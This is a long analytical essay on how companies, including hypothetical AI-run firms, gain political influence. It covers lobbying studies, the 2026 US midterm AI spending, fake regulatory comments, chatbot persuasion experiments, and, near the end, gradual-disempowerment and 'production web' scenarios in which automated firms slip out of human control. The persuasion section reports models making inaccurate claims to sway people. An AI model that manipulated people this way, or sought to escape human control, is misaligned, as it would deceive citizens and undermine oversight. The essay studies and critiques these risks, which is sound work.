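*Quid Pro Quo?* (Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, 2020) used share prices to test whether companies benefit financially from their campaign donations. It compared companies that had donated to candidates who narrowly won with companies that had donated to candidates who narrowly lost. Close races are decided almost by chance, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. If a supported candidate's victory were worth much to a company, investors would bid up the shares of companies that had backed winners. The study found no evidence of such a gain. This result applies to the modest, capped donations that companies make through their political action committees, and does not show what a $50 million super PAC could achieve.

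The evidence that money buys access is stronger because it comes from an experiment. Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices for a meeting about a bill. Everyone who wanted to attend had donated to campaigns. The organisation mentioned the donations to a randomly chosen group of offices and told the rest only that the visitors were local constituents. The member of Congress or chief of staff became available in eight of the 64 offices that were told about the donations (12.5 percent) and three of the 127 that were not (2.4 percent). These counts are small, so the size of the difference is uncertain, though its direction is clear. The experiment also did not test whether the donors changed anyone's mind.

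Access may matter most through its effect on what legislators believe. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) surveyed senior congressional staff and compared their guesses about public opinion in their districts with polling estimates. Most guessed badly, and those with more contact with business groups tended to be further off. This correlation doesn't show that the contact caused the errors, since staff who already sympathise with business may seek out its lobbyists. The survey is still some of the best evidence on agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems legislators take up. This is the hardest kind of influence to study, because an issue successfully kept off the agenda never comes to a vote.

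Corporate involvement is easier to trace in the drafting of bills. In 2013 *The New York Times* reported that recommendations from the bank Citigroup made up more than 70 lines of an 85-line House bill on derivatives, and Congress passed a version of that provision the following year in a large spending bill. In the state legislatures, *USA Today* and its partners found 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from models written by companies and campaign groups, and more than 2,100 of those bills became law. The copying does not prove that the models changed what legislators did, because a legislator who already wanted such a bill might have used a model to save time.

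Blocking a law is usually easier than passing one. Amy McKay (2012) re-examined data on 77 proposals from around 1980 and estimated that it took about three and a half lobbyists in favour of a proposal to offset one against it. Automated firms would benefit from this only where existing law suits them, as it already does in the United States. No routine check there reveals whether a human or an AI runs an LLC, and changing that would need new legislation.

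There is also good evidence that personal connections are worth money. Officials often become lobbyists, and some later return to government, a pattern known as the revolving door. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24 percent on average, although the lobbyist knew as much about Congress as before. Clients had evidently been paying for the connection. They may not have gained anything from it, but companies that buy the same service year after year presumably think they do. Rich automated firms could not create many more such connections, because a senator has only so many former aides, and much of the firms' money would go into raising those aides' fees.

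### Quiet issues and prominent ones

Companies do best on questions that most voters ignore. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Managers tended to get the rules they wanted when the public was not interested, whichever party was in government. They had the expertise, and politicians had no votes to gain by opposing them. These advantages shrank once an issue became prominent.

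Federal regulation in the United States shows a similar pattern. Before an agency issues a rule, it must publish a draft and invite comments. Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 little-known rules and found that agencies moved their final rules towards what business had asked for, but not towards what other commenters wanted. This may be partly because businesses had better information, since a manufacturer knows what a safety rule will cost. But companies may gain more in total from 30 small changes that nobody else follows than from one famous victory.

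Companies can save very large sums through tax provisions that few voters have heard of. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a much reduced tax rate. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) found that 93 companies that had lobbied for the measure saved about $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying. The figure exaggerates what each company's lobbying achieved, because companies that had not lobbied got the same tax rate.

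The rules that matter most to automated firms get little public attention. Whether a company needs a human director, or whether an LLC can outlive its last member, would normally interest only a few specialists. Even Argentina's plan for automated companies became controversial only after President Milei advertised it abroad and Harari attacked it. An automated firm that wanted more legal freedom would probably gain more by lobbying for a technical amendment than by giving billions to a presidential candidate, as in Harari's scenario.

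### The AI industry's campaign groups in 2026

In the US elections of 3 November 2026, companies and investors spent heavily on AI regulation, which had become a very prominent issue. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups, wanted light federal rules, and a rival network, Public First, wanted stricter ones. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results.

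| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prominent backers | Investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future had a success rate of 85 percent, with two races still undecided, compared with 59 percent for Public First. But Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. They had spent $50.7 million on the primaries.

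The largest fight was over a Democratic primary in New York. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had written New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Including other groups, the total reached $27 million, according to Fortune (2026). Micah Lasher, whom neither side had spent much to elect, won with 39 percent of the vote and promised not to take cues from either side. Bores lost even though Public First outspent Leading the Future, and nobody can tell whether Leading the Future's $8 million caused his defeat.

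The victory also hurt Leading the Future. After the race OpenAI's staff protested, and Brockman dropped plans to give a second $25 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that in the final weeks of the campaign a linked group spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Graham lost. In Florida the network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect and publicly supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed.

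Groups like these may gain more by frightening politicians than by electing them. Their model is Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. In 2024 it spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who had criticised the industry, and Brown lost. Other politicians could see that they might lose an election if they opposed the industry. If such a threat works, the group doesn't have to carry it out, so its influence doesn't appear in the spending figures. But the threat works only if politicians believe it, and in 2026 Fairshake spent $64 million against Brown, who won. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to fear the AI industry's groups less after those groups also did poorly.

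Money from an AI company's leaders also supported the winning side, so the election was not simply a defeat for AI money. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections. When companies in one industry want different laws, their spending partly cancels out. That protection would disappear if all the large automated firms wanted the same laws.

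### The votes on data centres

Voters were more united on data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 41 local ballot measures in ten states, all but one of which went against the industry. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Several towns in Ohio banned data centres outright, others banned those using more than 25 megawatts of power, and a community in Wisconsin will now vote on any development costing more than $450 million. The election website Ballotpedia's count for the whole of 2026 is slightly higher, with 47 decided measures, of which 46 favoured tighter limits, according to *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026).

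The industry seems to have spent far more than its local opponents. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites an estimate of 100 to 1 from Data Center Resistance, but that group campaigned for the restrictions and so has an interest in a high figure. Local campaigners also had help from candidates' advertising. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* reports that campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on general-election advertisements about data centres, almost all of them hostile.

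The votes are good evidence that money can fail when people are paying attention and the costs affect them directly. Voters blamed data centres for their monthly electricity bills. A few years earlier, the same projects had been a matter of zoning permits that drew little public attention, and in parts of the South technology companies had local officials sign nondisclosure agreements about them. The industry lost much of its advantage when the issue became public, as Culpepper's argument predicts.

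But these towns were not a random sample of the country. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of the restrictions were in Ohio, and that some only added approval or zoning requirements. More than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions, which people organise where opposition is already strong. A company that loses a vote can also build in the next county. Corporations could therefore lose many such local votes and still dominate national politics.

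On the same day, big spending seems to have worked in California against Proposition 40, a proposed one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires' wealth. Opponents raised more than $375 million, outspent supporters 250 to 1, and were on course to defeat the measure when the Straits Times report appeared. *The Populist Paradox* (1999), Elisabeth Gerber's study of ballot measures, found that business groups were much better at defeating measures than at passing them. That fits the tax vote but not the data-centre votes, where the industry was also mostly trying to stop new restrictions. Perhaps the difference is that families can see their electricity bills, while the effects of a tax on billionaires are easier to dispute.

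### Why one election cannot settle the matter

Many well-funded candidates lost in November, but Republicans did badly overall. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran. Musk spent $205 million in Texas on a Senate candidate who lost, but who might have lost by more without the money. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes that AI was newly prominent but that many factors drove the results. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but voters can care about an issue and still vote for the party they would have chosen anyway. Hashim judges that AI did not decide most people's votes outside some local races.

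The same difficulty affects evidence that money wins elections. The House candidate who spends more wins over 90 percent of the time, according to OpenSecrets figures in Fortune. But donors prefer to give to likely winners, so popularity could explain both the money and the victory. Steven Levitt (1994) reduced this problem by studying pairs of candidates who faced each other more than once, because each candidate's appeal stays roughly the same between races. He found that spending an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, raised a candidate's vote share by less than a third of a percentage point, which could change the result only in the few races that are very close.

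Elections are also only the start of making policy. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) explains that any AI bill will normally need 60 votes in the Senate and that President Trump can veto it. The industry can therefore usually block a bill with the support of only 41 senators or the president, and most of the work of winning them over takes place after the election. If the new Congress passes strict AI laws against the industry's wishes, that will be much better evidence of voters' power than the election itself. If it passes no AI laws, lobbying will be one possible explanation, but Democrats also disagree among themselves about what the rules should be.

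## How automation could change lobbying and persuasion

Companies can already hire lobbyists, lawyers and advertising agencies, so an AI-run firm gains extra political influence only where AI does this work more cheaply or on a scale that people could not manage. Human-run firms can buy the same tools. The AI-run firm's advantage is that it relies on fewer employees, who might refuse to take part in a dishonest campaign or tell a reporter about it.

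### Which work AI makes cheaper

Following legislation is nearly all office work, and AI could make it much cheaper. The United States has about 90,000 local governments. If one employee who costs $80,000 a year can follow 20 of them, following them all would take 4,500 employees and cost $360 million a year. If an AI agent could follow each one for $50 a year, the total would be $4.5 million. These prices are invented, but the newsletter business that Fable 5.2 set up for Ethan Mollick has already read public agendas from 201 cities and counties. A company that hears of a zoning change before its neighbours do can act while few people are paying attention, which is when companies tend to get their way.

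Drafting legislation is also mostly labour. An AI could write 20 versions of an amendment overnight and estimate how much each would save the company. But large companies could afford to draft bills long before AI, and legislators copied thousands of those bills. The company still has to find a legislator who will introduce the amendment.

Lack of access limits direct contact with legislators much more than lack of labour does. Software can write to every state legislator in a few minutes, but each meeting still takes up somebody's time. An AI has never worked for a senator, and it would pay the same fee as any other client to hire someone who has. Access also depends on trust. Lobbyists have good reason to be accurate, because a legislator they mislead may never meet them again. An AI-run firm could escape a bad reputation by forming a new company, so legislators would have reason to be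 wary of unfamiliar companies.

### Fake comments

Public comments on draft regulations are easy to fake because they require no meeting. The largest known case happened in 2017, before modern chatbots existed. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. An industry group, Broadband for America, had spent $4.2 million generating more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 49 cents each.

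The group's campaign relied on lead generators, firms that collect consumers' details for marketing. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, roughly what the industry had spent on the comments.

Both sides of the debate had fake comments, as Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) points out. Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* attributes another 7.7 million to a 19-year-old college student who opposed the repeal. One student with software had nearly matched the industry's campaign, so producing comments in bulk was already easy. A language model can add variety by wording every comment differently. Farrell and Schneier, in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns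 are Coming*, argued that investigators detected the 2017 campaign because it was relatively crude, and that AI would make such comments look genuine.

There is no good evidence that the fakes decided the matter. The FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, already supported the repeal.

A case in Southern California is harder to judge. In June 2025 the region's air pollution regulator rejected rules that would have added fees to new gas appliances, starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater. More than 20,000 emails opposing the rules had arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. The regulator usually gets fewer than half a dozen comments on an agenda item. *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the regulator's cybersecurity team asked a small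 sample of the senders whether they had sent or authorised the emails. Of the five who replied, two said they had and three said they knew nothing about them.

Three out of five is too small a sample to show what share of the emails were false. Even if the five had been chosen at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. CiviClick's chief executive suggested that people had forgotten, and said that his company had contacted more than half a million residents. He also said that AI did not write the emails, though the product uses it for other things. The campaign may therefore have involved false participation, AI-assisted participation, both or neither.

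The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five, so one changed vote would have produced a tie. People inside the agency believed the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. But Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* also describes other pressures on the board. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, an appeals court had struck down a gas ban in Berkeley, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting objected to the cost. The Los Angeles Times' *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), an opinion article by critics of the gas industry, describes similar cases in North Carolina and in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten residents disowned messages sent in their names.

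Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the comment count on the main federal comment website without writing extra comments. The form asked how many people a comment represented and accepted any number up to 999,999. Marcum and Haddad tested this on a public-lands proposal, and the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a research-grant proposal that had received about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question on 4 September.

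The number of comments on a proposed rule should not matter much in law. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) explains that the federal statute on rulemaking does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Members of the public tend to see commenting as a kind of vote, while regulators mainly want technical information, according to the Federalist Society's *Public input in agency rulemaking*. An automated firm that wanted to change federal rules would therefore do better to file one well-researched comment on each of a thousand obscure proposals than to file a million comments on a famous one. This would be legal, and agencies already tend to change little-known rules in the direction that businesses request.

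### Letters that officials cannot tell apart

Elected officials have more reason than regulators to care how many people write to them. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators would treat letters written by software as real. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner used the letters to train GPT-3, then the most advanced language model. They then sent 7,200 legislators about 35,000 emails, some written by students and some by the model. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports that the response rates differed by only 2 percent overall, and not at all on three of the issues.

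Many offices answer nearly every letter, so a reply does not prove that a legislator believed the letter or changed position because of it. But the small gap suggests that most offices could not identify the machine-written letters, or did not try, even though the model was far weaker than today's.

Automated letters could crowd out letters from constituents. Suppose a legislator normally gets 100 letters about a bill, all from constituents, and software adds 900 more. If the legislator cannot tell them apart, each letter has only a one in ten chance of coming from a constituent. A sensible legislator would give each one much less weight, so constituents' letters would lose most of their value even though constituents could still write.

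The loss would hurt most citizens more than large companies. A large company whose emails no longer count can still send a lobbyist, but most citizens have no other way to reach a legislator between elections. Flooding an office with emails could therefore help a company even if nobody believed them. This works best for a company that wants to keep the law as it is, because officials who ignore their mail will hear less demand for change. Officials who dislike what the public wants would also have an excuse to call the letters fake. In Southern California, the two people who confirmed their emails had taken part honestly, but their views are now suspect along with the rest.

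Crowding out matters less where officials never gave much weight to the number of comments, as in most federal rulemaking. Crowding out is most plausible on small boards, where a dozen letters used to be a lot. Officials can also rely on participation that is harder to fake, such as attendance at meetings, though meetings favour people who have free evenings or whose employers pay them to attend.

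So far the argument rests mostly on reasoning. Marcum and Paine counted an average of about 279,000 published comments a year on federal rules from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. But much of that growth came before good chatbots, and a few dockets with large organised campaigns account for much of the total. Nobody has measured whether officials now trust their mail less, but repeating the 2020 experiment would be one way to find out. If legislators have started to discount all messages, they should reply less often than they did then to the students' letters as well as to the model's.

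### Persuading voters

A firm that wants to change what voters think no longer has to pay a person for each conversation. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in December 2025 on chatbots that argued for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. About 2,300 Americans spoke to one for roughly six minutes. Those who heard the case for the candidate they opposed, Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, moved two to four points towards that candidate on a 100-point scale, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the shift was about ten points. The American effects were weaker a month later, and few people changed how they planned to vote. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may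 influence voting intentions* (2025).

A much larger study, published in *Science* at the same time, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 77,000 responses from British adults who discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, which counts against the common fear that AI will persuade people by exploiting what it knows about them. A month after people had talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

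The models emphasized facts, but only about 81 percent of all their claims were accurate. A model that has to produce many facts tends to run out of accurate ones. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent when its instructions stressed information.

Many of the same researchers tested AI against skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited debaters, including four world champions, paid them to research the issues and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the average shift each group achieved, in percentage points, and how much further the AI moved people.

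| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to come mostly from speed, which let it produce more claims in the same time. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. Listeners were also poor at spotting false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up had almost no connection with how much the partner got wrong.

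These effects had faded when the team contacted people again five to ten months later. In that group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A company trying to win an election this way would have to reach voters shortly before they voted, or keep talking to them.

Changing minds may matter less than getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people in Britain to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, with their own names and email addresses. The share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher in the first experiment, and 19.7 points higher in the second, than among people who had chatted about something neutral. The effect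 was mostly on people who already sympathised with the cause. An automated firm could use the same method to find its sympathisers and ask them to write to a regulator. Their letters would be genuine, so checking the senders' identities would not stop the campaign.

### From paid surveys to real campaigns

The experiments paid people to take part, but a campaign has to reach people who are busy with other things. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, sent texts from an AI assistant to more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 responded, about 1%, according to the group's own figures in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). If one in 20 of them changed their vote, the campaign would have moved about 500 votes. That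 could decide a very close race, but Taylor won easily.

Another firm, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, a similar rate. Some people talked to its software for hours. Others find political texts irritating, including a woman in Cleveland who was getting up to five a day (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). More texts from more firms would probably lower the response rate for everyone.

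Distrust also limits how well AI can persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT's arguments for the consensus view among economists persuaded people less when they perceived the chatbot as politically biased. Research cited by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggests that labeling a message as AI-written does not have the same effect. Voters may therefore care more about whose side a messenger is on than about whether it is human. A firm arguing openly for its own tax cut would be at a disadvantage, which gives it a reason to conceal its role by using a group with a friendlier name.

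The companies that make popular chatbots have much less trouble getting attention, because hundreds of millions of people already use their products every week. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that developers could tilt a dispute by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides had equal access to the models. Only a few AI developers have this power, whether people or AI systems manage them. An AI-run shop or haulage company would still have to text strangers, as other companies do.

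### How citizens could gain

The same tools also make politics cheaper for people who could never afford lobbyists. Suppose a lawyer would charge $20,000 to analyse a 400-page draft regulation that affects a tenants' group. A large landlord can pay that. If AI can do most of the work for $20, the landlord saves money, and the tenants can take part for the first time. Persuasive software may be cheap as well. In the 2025 *Science* study, a small, freely available model became about as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o after the researchers added a second model to choose its best replies.

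Officials can also use AI to listen to constituents. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (Schneier, 2025) describes legislators using it to collect constituents' views and to help run large citizens' assemblies. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* discusses experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch in which AI-assisted replies from legislators increased constituents' trust. An office that uses AI to sort 10,000 letters by argument might notice the 12 that contain something new, whether or not software wrote the rest.

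Unlike companies, citizens also have friends they can try to persuade. In *AI and Voter Engagement*, Schneier imagines supporters asking their AI assistants to write to people they know, drawing on years of messages between them. The experiments that found AI so persuasive all involved strangers, so they do not show that a company's chatbot could compete with a friend. But if assistants start sending such messages to everyone in an address book, people may come to distrust messages from friends as they now distrust texts from campaigns.

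Citizens lose low-profile policy fights mainly because each of them has little at stake, and cheap AI tools do not change that. If a rule costs each of a million households $10 a year and earns one company $10 million, the company will follow it closely and hardly any household will. AI makes it easier to object, but somebody still has to notice the rule and care enough to start. A personal AI assistant that watched for such rules and offered to file objections could help citizens more than any improvement in AI writing, though it would also send officials many more letters.

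Rival firms' automated campaigns may partly cancel out in their effect on opinion, as their political spending does, unless only one firm has noticed the issue. But an official who gets 50,000 automated letters from each side still has 100,000 letters to deal with, which makes letters from real constituents harder to find.

### What would decide which effect is larger

Much depends on whether officials can easily confirm that a message comes from a real constituent who agreed to send it. If they can, a citizen who uses AI to write a better letter still counts as one citizen, and a firm gains nothing by inventing 10,000 more. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, adopted recommendations on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments in 2021 (*Adoption of Recommendations*). In October 2026 it asked for views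 on how agencies process comments, so the question is still open five years later.

Changes in the rules would be better evidence of whom AI helps than the number of comments. If AI mainly helps citizens, small groups should file more technical comments, and agencies should adopt more of their suggestions. If it mainly helps firms, agencies should side with business on even more little-known rules. Researchers have already compared comments with final rules, and could do so again for rules written since 2023.

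Equal access to AI would still leave a large inequality, because reaching people costs money. At three cents a text, the Wisconsin campaign's 1.1 million messages would have cost about $33,000, which is trivial for a large company but more than many neighbourhood groups spend in a year. As AI makes it easy for everyone to produce good arguments, political influence will depend more on reach and personal access, which rich firms can still buy more easily than citizens can.

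## What happens to voters when the state no longer depends on their work

Even a government that hears mostly from companies has reason to keep its citizens content, because it needs them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army and police. A general strike can force a government to back down between elections, even against skilled lobbying. According to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, AI could take this power away from citizens even if they keep the right to vote.

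### Why governments need their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments broadly give people what they want, partly because people act deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. They think a less visible reason may matter more. Economies and governments run on human work, so they fail if they neglect the people who do it. In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. The economy therefore consists mostly of people making things for other people.

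In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine similarly argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten a leader's hold on power, through votes or revolt. A government that taxes wages gains from building schools, since educated workers earn more. A software company offers its engineers free meals because they could leave for a rival.

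Armies have given people similar leverage. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine cite research on how weapons changed ancient societies. Because bronze was scarce, a small elite with chariots and bronze weapons dominated the battlefield. Ironworking later made it possible to arm large infantries, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can decline to enforce a law they think unjust.

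AI could weaken all these kinds of leverage at once. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to do the harder work around them. AI could eventually do nearly all mental work, including any new jobs that automation creates. Wages would then shrink as a share of the economy, and the government would collect most of its taxes from automated firms. Software could also run much of the police, the army and the civil service. The government would then lose little revenue by closing a university, and a strike would hardly affect it.

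Kulveit and colleagues expect each loss of influence to speed up the others. Automated firms could use their profits to lobby for rules that let them replace more people, which would raise their profits again. No person or AI has to plan this. If automation is profitable, a company that insists on human managers loses business to one that does not, and a country with a human civil service may fall behind its rivals.

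They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but have little say in what the economy produces. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford necessities because automated firms outbid them for land and energy, and humanity could even die out. Automated firms could dominate politics even if people remain comfortable.

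### Whether people have to be useful to have power

The most doubtful premise is that citizens' power depends so heavily on their usefulness. Retired people do little paid work, yet democratic governments find it very hard to cut their pensions. Andrea Campbell found in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that older Americans became more active in politics as Social Security, the federal pension programme, grew. The programme gave them an income to defend and made it easier for them to take part. State payments can therefore lead people to organise rather than make them passive.

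But retired people live among workers who expect to retire one day and would object if the government abandoned pensioners. No democracy has yet had an electorate in which almost all voters do work the state doesn't need. The example of pensioners shows that people can have some influence through their votes even when the state doesn't need their work, but not how much they would keep if nearly everyone depended on the state.

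*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That progress might be interrupted, because if automation put a fifth of workers out of a job, the government would still need the other four-fifths, who could strike or elect a party that promised to stop automation.

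### Losing power without a coup

In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described how power might concentrate in the United States. She expects people to keep the vote. In her scenario, small groups within the parties decide who can stand for office, and increasingly leave the decision to AI systems run by big technology companies. These systems are biased towards candidates who approve of what the companies are doing. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who promises the most generous state handouts wins, and voters go along with this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs set foreign policy, choose what the country invests in and shape public opinion, including on whether AIs deserve rights.

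Hadshar thinks this is possible mainly because AI could replace the many willing people that large projects now need. Running Amazon or launching a coup requires the cooperation of thousands of people, some of whom may refuse. Money cannot buy unlimited work either, because people have particular skills, dislike certain tasks and become hard to coordinate in large numbers. With enough capable AI, a small group could carry out plans that most people would find abhorrent. Hadshar said she would not be very worried about extreme concentration if AI never improved beyond its level at the time.

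In the scenario, voters lose control largely because the companies' software influences who can stand for election, and not just because they lose their jobs. If the parties used competing systems, or an outsider could win a primary, people living on state payments could still elect a government that taxed the oligarchs. Hadshar acknowledges that almost everyone, including some of today's elites, would lose from extreme concentration of power and so would have reason to resist it. AI tools might also help a large majority organise faster than ever before.

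It would also be hard to tell whether this was political domination, because most voters in Hadshar's scenario do not contest foreign policy. A better test would be whether they could stop something they objected to, such as a war.

### Why a government might defer to firms that never lobby

A government that depends on taxes from automated firms may serve their interests even if they never lobby it. The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained this kind of influence, called the structural power of business, in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private companies decide how much to invest, where to build and how many people to hire. Officials can forbid a company to do something, but they usually can't order it to invest, so they have to make investment attractive. If investment falls, people lose their jobs and blame the government. A finance minister who wants to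 stay in office may therefore drop a new tax even if no company has lobbied against it.

Lindblom later compared the market to a prison, because the penalty for reforms that businesses dislike is automatic. Companies that expect lower profits invest less, without needing to coordinate or intend any political effect. Kulveit and colleagues list this as one way economic power becomes political power, since politicians may favour rich firms simply to keep their own regions prosperous.

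Automation would weaken one part of this power, because a firm with no employees cannot threaten to lay anyone off. Data centres, for example, offer a town few permanent jobs, which may have made it easier for voters to reject them in 2026.

The firm's taxes would matter much more, however. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, of which ten automated firms pay $6 billion each. It raises their taxes by 10 percent, expecting another $6 billion. If one firm leaves the country, the other nine pay a total of $59.4 billion, and the government has less money than before. If a thousand firms had paid $60 million each, the government would still gain from the increase unless more than 90 of them left. A few giant firms would therefore have far more of this power than many small ones.

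In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine treat a large rise in this share as a warning sign. For comparison, they report that oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

Structural power has limits. In 1970 the US Congress passed strict laws on air pollution and safety at work, although much of industry objected. Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein (1988) used a mathematical model to show that a government can redistribute a great deal of income without reducing investment if it taxes what owners take out of their companies but not what they reinvest. But companies that expect such a tax invest less until it takes effect. The tax would also miss an algorithmic entity, which has no owners to take money out.

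### Companies that trade mostly with one another

Lindblom's companies still needed human customers. In an online essay in 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined a group of companies that could do without them. In the story, companies first use AI to recommend business decisions and then let it make the decisions itself, because the most automated companies close deals fastest. These companies come to prefer one another as partners, since human negotiators slow negotiations down. Eventually, automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing form what Critch calls a production web, a closed loop in which they can supply each other with everything they need.

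Each of these companies tries only to produce and sell more, not to gain power over people. But a factory that buys electricity from an automated utility and sells robots to an automated mine has no customers who need clean drinking water. According to a later version by Critch and Stuart Russell, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, such companies would have "no production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being". Replacing one company's managers would not help much, because a company that slowed down to protect people would lose its contracts to the others.

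In 2024 Critch gave a 50 percent chance that people would gradually hand control to AI in a way that led to human extinction, with most of the risk falling between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal judgement, and the production web scenario behind it does not explain how people would first lose control of governments and companies. Automated companies would need land, building permits, grid connections and courts that enforce their contracts, all of which a government that still answered to people could withhold. Companies with human owners would also have to produce something the owners wanted, or at least pay them. The production web is therefore most dangerous where people have already lost control of both the government and the companies, and it would make that loss harder to reverse.

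### What oil states show

No country has yet replaced most of its workers with AI, so supporters of the argument look for evidence in rentier states, whose governments rely largely on rents, such as oil revenue, and less on taxing their citizens. If citizens' usefulness to the state protects their political rights, oil wealth should make governments less democratic.

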